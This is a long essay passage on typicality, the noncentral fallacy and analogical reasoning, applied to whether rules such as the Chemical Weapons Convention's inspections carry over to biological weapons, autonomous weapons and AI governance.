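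Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the reason some members of a category seem more typical than others. They took 20 members from each of six categories and had 400 students list the attributes of these items, with a minute and a half for each. Four categories had only one attribute that belonged to all 20 members, and two had none. Even the shared attributes weren't always informative, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread. The members that students considered typical were those that shared the most attributes with other members. A car, the best example of a vehicle, has much more in common with trucks and buses than an elevator does, and the elevator ranked last of the 20.

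Arguing from a category usually works because a typical member probably has whatever feature most members have. Sharing such features is what makes it typical. The same argument is riskier for an untypical member, such as an elevator in the category of vehicles, even if everyone agrees that it belongs there.

But a typical member isn't necessarily an important or dangerous one. Among weapons, the gun came first and the bomb fourth, but fists came fourteenth, just ahead of rockets and poison. Among vehicles, the wheelchair ranked just above the tank. A rocket is a poor example of a weapon only in that it has little in common with knives and clubs. Its rank doesn't show how much damage its explosives can do.

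People also treat typical members of a category as better evidence. In 1990, Osherson and colleagues reported that people were more willing to believe that all birds have some unfamiliar property after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins do. People even found robins more convincing evidence about all birds than about ostriches. That can't be right, because if all birds have the property, ostriches have it too.

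In *Typicality and reasoning fallacies*, Shafir, Smith and Osherson (1990) tested a related prediction with short descriptions of people, such as Linda, who is 31, bright and outspoken. Some participants rated how typical each person was of a category, and others rated how likely the person was to belong to it. People who were rated more typical of a category were also rated more likely to belong to it. If people reason about technology in the same way, a disaster with a well-known pesticide such as DDT will damage the reputation of all pesticides more than an equally bad disaster with an obscure one.

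### How often the fallacy persuades

The preference for typical members also gives people some protection. Jönsson and Hampton (2012) describe the *modifier effect*, which Connolly and colleagues had reported in 2007. People think "Chinese apples are sweet" is less likely to be true than "Apples are sweet". In the original experiment, 40 participants rated sentences of this kind from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). Strößner's reanalysis gives these averages:

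| Kind of sentence | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| No modifier | Ravens are black | 8.38 |
| Typical modifier | Feathered ravens are black | 7.72 |
| Untypical modifier | Jungle ravens are black | 6.88 |
| Two modifiers | Young jungle ravens are black | 6.49 |

The participants still used the category. Sentences that got high ratings without a modifier also tended to get high ratings with an untypical one (the correlation was 0.60). People evidently thought jungle ravens were probably like other ravens, but were less sure of it. Relevant knowledge mattered more than the category. The rating for "Limousines are long" fell by 4 points when the limousines were "inexpensive", probably because people know cheaper cars tend to be smaller.

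So the noncentral fallacy should persuade less often when the audience hears what is unusual about the case. Few people would accept that "a minister jailed for a peaceful march" is probably greedy. Calling him a "criminal" is more persuasive because it leaves out the march. Most people know what King did, so the argument is unlikely to mislead them about him. It is more likely to mislead them about a new technology, because most know its category and not much else, so it helps to describe the technology before anyone names the category.

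These experiments were about ravens and sofas, which few people feel strongly about. An angry or frightened audience may pay less attention to the unusual feature, even when a speaker mentions it.

The modifier effect can also make people too cautious. Some participants in a study by Jönsson and Hampton accepted that all sofas have backrests but rejected the claim that all handmade sofas do, although the second claim follows from the first. The mistake was less common when people saw both sentences together. In other experiments, even a meaningless adjective lowered ratings of such claims. A company might therefore make its pesticide seem less dangerous by calling it "botanical", whether or not it is any less poisonous.

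### Surgeons with knives

Several readers told Alexander that philosophers already had a name for his fallacy. They meant the *fallacy of accident*, which goes back to Aristotle and which textbooks describe as applying a general rule to a case that is an exception to it. A standard example runs as follows:

1. Cutting people with knives is a crime.
2. Surgeons cut people with knives.
3. So surgeons are criminals.

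If the first line means that cutting people is always a crime, the argument is valid but the line is false. If it means that cutting people is usually a crime, the line is true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

The two fallacies are closely related, but the mistake comes at a different point. The argument about surgeons wrongly classes them as criminals, so the right reply is to deny the label. King really was a criminal, and the argument against the statue goes wrong only afterwards, by assuming he had the faults of other criminals. His defenders therefore lose the argument if they deny the label.

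### Vehicles in the park

The same problem arises in law. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart used it to argue that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. According to *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999), Hart thought the ban plainly covered an automobile. Later writers have asked whether it also covers ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs.

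Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with the example of a military truck from the Second World War that stands on a pedestal as a memorial. The students ranked trucks second only to cars as typical vehicles, yet this one can't run anybody over or disturb a picnic. According to *Revisting Hart v. Fuller* (Tamanaha, 2008), Hart held that people can know the core meaning of a rule without considering its purpose, while Fuller held that understanding a rule always involves considering its purpose. Tamanaha sees a strong consensus on Hart's side.

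Suppose the city banned vehicles to protect children. A resident who argues that the memorial will endanger children because it is a vehicle commits the noncentral fallacy. It isn't a fallacy to argue that the rule bans the memorial because it is a vehicle, since that is a claim about what the rule requires, not about what the truck will do. A resident who argues this may even be right about the law. But the city council can still change the rule, and it has no reason to keep the memorial out unless something is wrong with the memorial itself.

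Typicality is a poor guide to what the council should do. The students thought a wheelchair was a slightly better example of a vehicle than a tank, but a sensible council would admit wheelchairs and keep out tanks.

### The stolen airplane

A court had to decide a case of this kind in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). The National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919 made it a federal crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. According to Judge Phillips's earlier opinion for the appeals court, William McBoyle was charged with causing a stolen Waco airplane to be taken from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma, on October 10, 1926. He was sentenced to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine, and the appeals court upheld his conviction.

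The Act defined a motor vehicle as an automobile, a truck, a motorcycle or "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails, so the case depended on whether it was a vehicle. Justice Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, decided that it wasn't one under the Act. He wrote that in everyday speech the word calls up a picture of something that moves on land, and that people should have fair warning, in words they understand, of what the law will punish.

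The prosecutors didn't commit the noncentral fallacy by treating the airplane like a car, because it had the feature that made car theft a federal problem. A thief could take it into another state before the local police caught up, and faster than in any car. The prosecutors lost because a criminal law has to warn people as well as stop them, and the Act's wording didn't give clear warning that it covered airplanes. Congress fixed the wording in 1945 by adding aircraft to the Act.

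An untypical case can therefore fall outside the rule even if it deserves the same treatment as typical cases. The memorial truck, by contrast, arguably falls under the rule but doesn't deserve that treatment. Regulators who later had to decide whether a drone was an aircraft had to consider both whether the rules covered it and whether it deserved the same treatment as a typical aircraft.

### Can the charge be made against any rule?

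Every category has untypical members, so a person who dislikes a general rule can always claim to be an exception. A driver caught speeding might say that he isn't a typical speeder. Readers of Alexander's essay worried that people would cite the fallacy mainly to attack arguments they already disliked.

The driver still has to name a difference that matters, as does someone who says only that "AI is different". Driving an ambulance with the siren on may be such a difference, but driving a red car is not.

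*Sticker Shortcut Fallacy* makes a deeper objection, that nobody can say which members are central. Al Capone may be many people's idea of a criminal, but he was convicted of tax evasion. For a record company, typical theft might be illegal downloading, while an office worker might think first of a colleague who takes credit for her work. Rosch's students agreed about which fruits and vehicles were typical, but that doesn't show that people agree about "theft" or "criminal", where they have something to gain from the answer. One commenter replied that people usually agree on which cases are clearer members than others and disagree mainly about where to draw the line.

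The argument about probability doesn't depend on who is right. The 10 percent in the table depends only on how many marked members have F, whether or not those members are central.

According to the essay, people use a label to avoid defending a claim that is harder to prove. Murder is unlawful killing, and an execution by the state is lawful, so someone who calls capital punishment murder is assuming that it ought to be unlawful, which the other side disputes. The essay recommends asking why the label matters. If someone calls an AI system a weapon, for example, you can ask what follows. If they answer that only the army should have it, they have to defend that claim, since kitchen knives can be weapons too.

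This is good advice, but the essay's claim that people rarely make the mistake by accident is less convincing. Alexander thought people often mislead themselves this way. A listener who hears "radioactive" and thinks of bombs may have no hidden claim to protect.

### Condemning the whole category

Some people object to everything in a category, typical or not. *Defending the non-central fallacy* quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who asks readers to imagine a man who runs a charity for the poor. Too few people donate, so he points a gun at well-off strangers, takes their money and spends it all on food for the hungry. We would still call him a thief. Huemer thinks the government does much the same when it threatens to jail people who don't pay their taxes.

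Huemer thinks a government may tax people to prevent a breakdown of society, just as a starving person may steal bread. But nobody may steal to pay for an art museum, so he thinks a government shouldn't tax people for one either.

This argument doesn't commit the noncentral fallacy. It starts from the principle that taking people's property without consent requires a very good reason, and applies it to taxation because Huemer thinks taxation really does take property without consent. A critic has to attack the principle or deny that taxation fits it. One reader did the latter in the comments, arguing that people who use public roads and choose to stay in a country have agreed to its taxes in a way that nobody agrees to a burglary. The defender answered that accepting food from a kidnapper isn't consent to the kidnapping. They were still far from agreeing, but they were arguing about consent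 instead of the word "theft".

A pacifist can object to a new weapon in the same way, however unusual the weapon is. But this defense works only for moral judgments. Whether inspectors can find a hidden weapon depends on its size, its materials and where its owners keep it, not on any general principle about weapons.

### When a crude rule is better

Alexander acknowledged that a person might refuse to make exceptions in order to keep a clear line. If people may steal whenever it does more good than harm, thieves will claim that their thefts do. A rule against all theft is easier to enforce.

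The earlier numbers show when this makes sense. Suppose the 1,000 members are vehicles at the park gate, F is "dangerous" and the mark is a permit for harmless vehicles. A ban on all vehicles wrongly turns away the 50 harmless ones. A rule that admits only vehicles with a permit lets in 5 dangerous ones and turns away 5 harmless ones, so it makes 10 mistakes instead of 50.

But drivers may forge permits. If more than 40 of the 945 dangerous vehicles without a permit get in with a forged one, the exception causes more mistakes than the ban. Even without forgery, the exception is no better than the ban if letting in a dangerous vehicle is nine times as bad as turning away a harmless one, because 5 × 9 + 5 = 50.

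A strict rule can be sensible even for an untypical technology that is probably harmless, if exceptions would be too easy to abuse. Supporters of the rule should then give that reason rather than claim that the technology is as dangerous as others in its category. That reason can be tested, for example by checking whether inspectors can tell real permits from forged ones.

### The opposite mistake

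A person who has learned about the noncentral fallacy may start excusing things merely because they are untypical. Poison ranked sixteenth of the 20 weapons for typicality, but it still kills people. *Defending the non-central fallacy* imagines a chief whose tribe throws people into lava after every eclipse. When visitors call this ritual sacrifice, the chief accuses them of the non-central fallacy, because typical sacrifices go to false gods and his gods are real. That difference doesn't make the practice any less harmful to the people thrown into the lava.

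People can also excuse a typical member of a category by pointing to an untypical one. Someone might argue that if King was a criminal and a good man, perhaps bank robbers aren't so bad. This works no better than the argument against the statue, since bank robbers lack the qualities we admire in King.

*Revisiting Non-centrality* suggests that, instead of calling each other's arguments fallacies, people list how the case resembles the typical one and how it differs. For taxation and theft, it lists the similarity that both take money without consent, and the differences that most people accept taxation and that society arguably can't function without it. Such a list keeps the conversation going and guards against both mistakes because it includes similarities as well as differences. But it doesn't show how much each item matters. A tobacco company could list twenty differences between its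 new cigarette and the old ones, and the list would be worthless if the smoke were the same.

### Borrowed alarm and borrowed comfort

When people commit the fallacy about a technology, they often judge it by a notorious member of its category. Alexander's examples include the complaint that using genetic engineering to cure diseases is eugenics. If eugenics means trying to improve the gene pool, the complaint may be accurate. But people are horrified by eugenics because governments sterilized people against their will and the Nazis murdered them, and a treatment that a patient freely chooses involves neither. There may be good objections to the treatment, such as unknown side effects in later generations, but they have to be based on facts about the treatment itself.

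The same mistake can lead people to borrow a rule that is too strict. Many household smoke detectors contain a tiny amount of the radioactive metal americium. A lawmaker who thinks of "radioactive materials" as bomb fuel might want armed guards wherever anyone keeps them, which makes sense for a store of plutonium but not for a smoke detector. Likewise, "artificial intelligence" covers both spam filters and systems that choose targets for missiles, and a licensing rule written for the targeting systems could make it needlessly hard to block spam.

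A well-controlled typical case can make an untypical one seem controllable too. Genetically modified corn has been on sale for decades, and if a variety turns out to be harmful, farmers can stop planting it. This good record is weak evidence about whether anyone could stop a *gene drive* that went wrong, though someone might conclude from it that regulators know how to handle genetically modified organisms. A gene drive is a genetic modification designed to spread through a wild population, for example to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. It spreads without farmers planting it, so they can't stop it the way they can stop a variety of corn.

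The well-controlled example may itself be the untypical one. Elevators are driverless vehicles that people have used safely for generations, but they run in their own shafts, away from cyclists and other traffic. A salesman could still cite them in support of driverless cars, though the students who put elevators last among the vehicles would probably have noticed the difference.

The same thing can happen with software. Developers routinely find flaws in their programs and send out corrections. That precedent is reassuring for AI in general, but not for a published model that other people have already copied and changed.

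Judging a new technology by a typical case can do serious harm, whether it makes people too alarmed or too comfortable. Unnecessary rules might delay a cure for years, and patients would die waiting. A legislature can repeal such rules once it sees the mistake, but nobody may be able to recall a gene drive. That is a reason to check a comforting comparison especially carefully when the harm would be permanent, but it doesn't make the alarming comparison any more accurate.

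## What two technologies must share for a regulatory strategy to carry over

A rule can control every other technology in a class and still fail on one that is typical of the class and equally dangerous. Bears and carbon monoxide can both kill a family asleep in a cabin, but a strong door keeps out only the bears. A life insurance company can sensibly group them as "things that kill people in cabins", but that category doesn't help anyone choose a door because it leaves out how the danger gets in.

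Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are classed together as "weapons of mass destruction" because they can kill huge numbers of people. But a rule against a weapon works through a point of control, such as enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and the definition of the category doesn't require one. If a new technology could kill a million people, governments have good reason to worry about it and to look for a way to control it. Its deadliness doesn't give them a reason to expect inspections to work on it, even if inspections worked on something equally deadly.

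Two technologies can also share a point of control without causing the same harm. The treaty that protects the ozone layer now also limits hydrofluorocarbons, which hardly affect the ozone layer but come from the same industry as the chemicals that deplete it.

### Which similarities count

Counting similarities, the obvious way to judge an analogy, is unreliable because nobody knows how to count properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) attributes a version of this method to John Stuart Mill, who thought that if two things share nine of ten properties, there is a 90 percent chance that one has any further property of the other. People who draw up such lists usually want a particular answer. Chemical and biological weapons are both lethal, banned and widely hated, and someone who wants a higher score can add that both drift on the wind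 and frighten soldiers.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard. She wrote an analogy as a table with a column for each case, which makes it easy to see what the argument about treaties lacks.

| | Chemical weapons | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Can kill thousands of people | Can kill thousands of people |
| Inferred similarity | Inspectors can police a ban | Inspectors can police a ban? |

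Hesse compared the two cases across the rows, but she also looked down the columns to see how the features within each case are connected. In the old case, the known feature must be causally connected to the inferred one, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. On Hesse's account, the comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved and can be created by friction, as when you rub your hands together.

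The table shows no link between a technology's ability to kill thousands of people and how easy it is to inspect. For example, a deadlier poison isn't any easier to find in a warehouse.

According to the encyclopedia, Hesse's causal condition is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its color, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so Franklin predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but his prediction was reasonable because the properties went together so reliably. He still wanted to test it, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." A government that copies a treaty for a new weapon is also running an experiment, but the result may take decades.

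Paul Bartha, another philosopher, allows for cases like Franklin's. Under his 2010 theory, an advocate must state a clear connection in the old case, which may be causal, statistical or mathematical. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to break it. The connection determines which features matter, so the advocate has to state it before anyone compares the two cases.

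This order can reverse the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because ancient Mars was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the Antarctic microbes are stronger evidence for life on ancient Mars than for life on Mars today.

An advocate of a new treaty should therefore explain why inspections worked on chemical weapons. The advocate might say that only a few factories make the ingredients and inspectors can visit them all, and a critic can then ask how many factories make the new weapon. Saying that chemical weapons are dangerous doesn't explain why inspections worked.

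Bartha claims only that an analogy that meets his criteria is worth investigating, not that its conclusion is probable. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* still objects that his theory depends on vague words such as "essential" and "critical" and doesn't show how to combine the criteria into a definite conclusion.

### The determination rule

Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, set the most exact standard for when an analogy holds. They wanted a rule that would let a computer draw conclusions by analogy only when those conclusions were justified. In their main example, Bob and John own 1982 Mustangs of the same model with the same engine. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but Bob's could be any color even if John's is red.

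The cars are exactly as similar in both arguments, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only one of the arguments is good. The explanation is that a car's make, model, engine, age and condition settle its price but not its color. Davies and Russell call this relation *determination*. In the simplest case, P determines Q if

(everything with P has Q) or (nothing with P has Q).

When several features settle the answer together, the rule becomes

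Q = *F*(P₁, P₂, ..., Pₘ),

which means that any two cases with the same values of P₁ to Pₘ have the same value of Q. Someone who knows that such a rule holds can take the answer from a single old case and apply it to a new one with certainty.

Whether a technology is dangerous would determine whether inspectors can police a ban on it only if they could police bans on every dangerous technology or on none. Hardly anyone believes either. Inspectors appear to be able to police a ban on chemical weapons but not one on biological weapons, and one such pair is enough to refute the rule.

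### One category, two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 was the first arms control agreement to ban an entire class of weapons. The convention had no formal provisions for verification, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004). A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or take its evidence to the United Nations Security Council.

The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979, people near an illicit facility in Sverdlovsk fell ill with anthrax, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been offensive biological weapons work at Sverdlovsk.

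The later Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has both declarations and inspections. In 1995, as Whitehair and Brugger recount in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, members of the BWC began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement to strengthen it. They often cited the CWC as their model.

On July 25, 2001, after six and a half years of talks, the United States withdrew its support and rejected both the draft protocol and any further effort to negotiate such an agreement (Rissanen, *United States Rejects Protocol*, 2001). The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the decision in a speech in Geneva, arguing that the chemical model "simply does not apply to biology" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

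Mahley attributed the CWC's inspection system to the way companies make the ingredients of chemical weapons. These ingredients have legitimate uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants produce them. They are also toxic and corrosive, so the plants need equipment that an inspector can recognize. The negotiators could therefore require every such plant to be listed and regularly inspected. If inspectors found one that wasn't listed, that alone would be suspicious.

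Almost any laboratory that does biological work on a significant scale could, under some conditions, do weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, if not tens of thousands, and that their number and locations kept changing. The draft protocol would have covered what he called an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those.

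Suppose a country has 100 chemical plants, all on the list. Inspectors who make 50 visits a year can see every plant every two years. Now suppose the country has 10,000 laboratories and lists 500 of them. With the same 50 visits a year, a randomly chosen laboratory has a 0.5 percent chance of being visited in a given year and about a 5 percent chance over ten years. The chance would be lower for a weapons laboratory that the government kept off the list. Mahley added that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not have produced accurate or complete information.

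Biological agents also grow, and a bacterial culture that doubles every half hour grows about a millionfold in ten hours if it has enough food and space. A chemical factory has to buy or make every ton of its ingredients, so inspectors can compare what came in with what went out. But a laboratory can destroy nearly all of its culture before a visit and grow it again afterward, so checking the quantity in its freezer is a poor method of control.

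### Technical and political causes

Mahley was defending his own government's decision, and other experts disagreed with it. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), Pearson, Dando and Sims called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". The Arms Control Association had warned that rejection would be a "stunning mistake", and pointed out that the US defense secretary believed 13 countries were seeking biological weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the report of a congressional hearing that introduces Mahley's testimony, former US ambassador James Leonard thought the draft was imperfect but would still make the country safer.

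The talks also had serious political problems. Ward argues they would have failed even without the American decision, because every government had to agree and some wanted to weaken the convention. Russia wanted only the Security Council, where it has a veto, to be able to authorize investigations. Its later proposal excluded evidence from defectors. Developing countries wanted aid for their laboratories, and proposed that technical help visits could replace arms control visits. Iran and others wanted to abolish the Australia Group, whose members restrict exports that could help a country make such weapons.

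Mahley worried that inspectors would learn American companies' trade secrets and details of U.S. biological defenses, and said that the Senate might not approve the draft.

If every government had honestly wanted inspections, Russia would not have insisted on a veto and Iran would not have attacked export controls, but inspectors would still have faced thousands of laboratories that they couldn't easily tell apart. The Clinton administration supported a protocol, but Ward reports that it shared its predecessor's doubts about whether anyone could verify compliance. It thought that more openness would deter some violations anyway. Two administrations that disagreed about the protocol both doubted that compliance could be verified, which makes it less likely that Mahley's government invented the problem as an excuse.

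The two kinds of cause also affected each other. Chemical companies have trade secrets too, but governments accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Mahley said the United States couldn't accept the risk to its companies because it thought inspections wouldn't help enough in stopping weapons programs. If inspections had been better at finding weapons, the United States might have accepted the same risk.

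Russia proposed threshold quantities, under which a facility with less than a set amount of a germ would have counted as complying with the convention. Ward thinks the proposal had a political motive, but it also had a technical flaw. A laboratory with a thousandth of the limit could exceed it after only ten doublings, which takes five hours if the culture doubles every half hour. Such a limit makes much more sense for chemicals, which can't reproduce.

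The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the idea that how dangerous a weapon is determines whether inspections will work. A treaty may still help against biological weapons even if inspectors can't find every violation, because a ban can make a weapon shameful and give other countries grounds to punish its use. Someone who says "a treaty can control it" should specify whether they mean that governments will sign a ban or that inspectors will catch those who break it.

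### A test in six questions

The theories of analogy and the history of the two conventions suggest six questions for anyone who wants to apply an old rule to a new technology:

1. Through what does the rule act?
2. Does the new technology have it?
3. Who must comply, and why would they?
4. Can anyone see a breach in time to stop it?
5. Could people survive a first failure?
6. Did the rule cause the earlier outcome at all?

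Suppose a town requires licenses for large dogs, bites become rarer, and a councillor proposes the same rule for venomous snakes, which are also dangerous pets. The dog license works because owners have to walk their dogs in public, where neighbors and police officers can check for a tag. A snake can spend its whole life in a tank in the bedroom, so the same check would not work, and the councillor can look for another point of control, such as the shops that sell snakes.

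A "no" to the second question is a reason to reject one rule, but not all regulation. Mahley rejected inspections modeled on the CWC but still recommended export controls and better preparation for an attack. Export controls apply to equipment sales, and preparation involves hospitals, so neither requires a complete list of laboratories.

The same point of control can work on one group and fail on another. A government may sign a treaty that lets inspectors into its own factories so that they can also inspect a rival's. A terrorist group hasn't signed the treaty and has no factories it wants the world to trust. Similarly, the threat of losing a license may make a company obey, but it won't affect a hobbyist who never had one.

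Answering the fourth question requires comparing the speed of detection with the speed of the harm. An annual inspection often finds a leaking tank before it poisons a river, but it is no use against something a laboratory can grow overnight, unless inspectors can recognize traces that remain for months.

The answer to the fifth question determines how reliable the rule has to be. If a rule stops 99 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. A shop can easily tolerate that risk of theft. If each success could start a pandemic, the same rule would be badly inadequate, despite its good record in shops.

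Finally, something other than the regulation may have brought the old technology under control. In the town with the dogs, perhaps the council began to require leashes in the same year as licenses, and the leashes prevented the bites. A country without chemical weapons may have none because of the treaty, or because its generals never thought them worth the trouble. Whether the regulation was the cause is usually the question that takes the most research. If it wasn't, the same rule might still work on the new technology, but its supporters need evidence other than the precedent.

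### Orchestras, elevators and ginger beer

Courts often have to decide cases about a new technology before legislators have written rules for it, so lawyers have long argued about how far to trust analogies. Patry (2006), in *Copyright and Analogical Reasoning*, describes three US Supreme Court copyright cases. In the first, a hotel relayed radio broadcasts to its guests' rooms. The Court compared this to hiring a live orchestra, for which the hotel would clearly need a license, and found the hotel liable. In the two later cases, the Court found that cable companies were not liable for relaying television broadcasts to their customers. It compared the relays to viewers turning on their own sets, which needs no license.

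A cable company resembles both the hotel and the viewer, and neither resemblance shows who should pay for the music and films. Patry suggests that the Court's real reason in the hotel case may have been to encourage an efficient licensing system. In 1976 Congress changed the law and reversed the result in all three cases.

Judge Richard Posner discussed these cases in a 2006 review of Lloyd Weinreb's *Legal Reason* (2005), a book that defends analogy as a valid, everyday form of reasoning. Posner thought Weinreb had confused how judges think with how they talk. In a passage that Patry quotes, he complained that analogy "tends to obscure the policy grounds that determine the outcome", so that readers focus on the orchestra and the radio and forget to ask what effects the ruling will have.

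*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) illustrates this complaint with a California case in which the court held an elevator owner to the same very high standard of care as a railroad. A law journal explained in 1915 that the two were evidently analogous, because passengers in both must trust their lives to the operator. Skeptics answer that elevators and railroads also differ in many ways, and that only someone who has already decided that operators should be responsible for helpless passengers can treat those differences as irrelevant.

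The law professor Cass Sunstein defends analogy because judges can agree that two cases are alike without agreeing on a complete theory of why. One judge may want to protect elevator passengers because owners can afford inspections, and another because passengers can't see the cable. They can decide the case together and leave the general rule until they know more. This is attractive when a technology is changing fast and a court can correct its mistakes in later cases, but less so when the first mistake may be irreversible.

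Scott Brewer, another defender, thinks a judge should start from a perceived similarity, state the rule that would explain it, and then check it against the cases. Schauer and Spellman point out that the judge's first impression may still come from a preference for one side. But once the judge has stated a rule, the losing side can challenge it.

*Analogies* (2006), a blogger's reply to Posner, denies that judges first decide and then look for words to justify the decision. People often work out a problem while writing down the answer, so an analogy may influence the decision as well as justify it. If so, a bad analogy can do more harm than Posner suggests.

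A judge can use an analogy and also state the reason for it, as Britain's highest court did in 1932. It held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a woman who became ill after drinking from a bottle with a dead snail in it, partly because she had no chance to examine the contents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made an elevator collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a worker injured by a defective crane. Somebody's carelessness had hurt people in all three cases, but the crane worker's case was different because he could examine the crane and knew about the defects.

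Courts also follow precedent for a reason that often doesn't apply to regulators of a new technology. If judges decide similar cases in the same way, people can plan their lives around the law, even where a precedent isn't ideal. This predictability is a good reason to treat two hotels alike, but it doesn't make an inspection scheme work, because how fast bacteria grow doesn't depend on what a court or treaty decided about something else.

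### Weapons that resemble soldiers

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) examines machines that can select and attack targets on their own. People usually compare them to other weapons or to soldiers. International law regulates how weapons are designed and what they can do, but it relies on training and punishment to control how soldiers behave.

An autonomous weapon can be legal to use if it is judged as a weapon but illegal if it is judged as a soldier. The law of war requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Crootof thought in 2018 that autonomous weapons couldn't do this by themselves, as a soldier must, but that a commander could still use them in ways that respected the distinction. For example, an army might use one only where there are no civilians.

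Both sides in the debate over banning autonomous weapons treat the machines as soldiers or as weapons, depending on which helps their argument. Supporters of a ban treat them as soldiers when they argue that robots can't show mercy, and as weapons when they argue that a ban can work because earlier weapons bans did. Opponents treat them as weapons when they say that armies can use them lawfully, and as soldiers when they say that robots won't get tired or take revenge. Crootof admits to having switched between the two comparisons in earlier work.

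Switching between comparisons can be legitimate. A driverless truck could reasonably count as a vehicle when a court applies the speed limit, and as a driver when the court decides who is responsible for a crash. Crootof asks only that people explain why a comparison suits the question at hand. The third question in the test helps here. Punishment deters soldiers because they fear prison. Since a machine has no such fear, a court would have to punish the people who built or deployed it, and it may be hard to show that any of them intended the crime.

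Crootof also makes two less common comparisons, to child soldiers and to animals. Like autonomous weapons, both can act unpredictably and cannot form the criminal intent that a war crime requires. But the law bans child soldiers to protect the children, which is no reason to ban a machine, and almost no law covers animals in combat. All these comparisons also suggest a single body on a battlefield, although an autonomous weapon could be malicious software or a network of sensors and robots. Crootof concludes that existing law can cover some of these weapons, but others will need new law.

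### Does anyone still need the analogy?

One objection is that such analogies are unnecessary. To use one well, a regulator has to know which features make the old rule work, and a regulator who knows that could check directly whether the new technology has them.

This is sometimes right. If you know that every snake of a certain species is venomous, you don't need to compare the one in your kitchen to the one that bit your neighbor. Experts may also need analogies less than other people. Schauer and Spellman report some evidence that people in certain fields become more reluctant to use analogies as their expertise grows. A lawyer who knows the principle of the ginger beer case can apply it to a defective car without asking how a car resembles a bottle.

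For Davies and Russell, an analogy is useful only if the old case provides information that the list of relevant features doesn't contain. You may be sure that model, age and condition determine the price of Bob's car and still have no idea what the price is. You find out by looking at what John's car is worth.

The same can be true of inspections. Diplomats might agree that the number of factories, the visibility of their equipment and the cooperation of their owners determine how often inspectors catch cheats, but still have no formula for calculating that rate. Years of experience with a similar industry could provide an estimate of it.

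The two technologies would have to be very similar, though, and they seldom match on everything that matters. Davies's later paper, *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), offers a statistical version of the rule, which he calls uniformity, for reasoning with probabilities instead of certainties. A more basic worry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people often use analogies because they don't know all the relevant features. For example, researchers test drugs on animals partly to discover effects that no theory predicted.

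An analogy can still help by suggesting what to test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was looking for drugs against muscle spasms and noticed that meperidine made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had done until then. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. Nobody had a list of the features that make a substance a painkiller. The similarity to morphine gave Schaumann a reason to test meperidine, but nobody gave it to patients on that basis alone.

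Governments could test an inspection scheme from another industry on a few dozen volunteer laboratories. Some of the laboratories would hide a harmless substitute for a forbidden germ, and the governments would count how many of the hidden samples the inspectors find.

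## Thermonuclear weapons as the reference class

Advocates of inspections for AI usually have an existing scheme in mind, most often the nuclear one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that nuclear models seem to dominate proposals about catastrophic risks.

The most powerful nuclear weapons are *thermonuclear* weapons, or hydrogen bombs. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima split atoms of uranium. A thermonuclear bomb uses an explosion like that one to make much lighter atoms fuse, which can release hundreds of times as much energy. It still needs uranium or plutonium to set it off, so a country that can't get those materials can't build either kind of bomb.

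### Proof, model or warning

Some people cite nuclear weapons as proof that rival countries can restrain themselves. Sam Altman admitted to the US Senate that a call for global AI rules might sound naive, but said that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent. He thought international standards were possible because only a few companies supply the necessary chips and the United States has power over them.

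The same argument came up in September 2026, as world leaders prepared to discuss AI at the United Nations. AFP published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argued that people have governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

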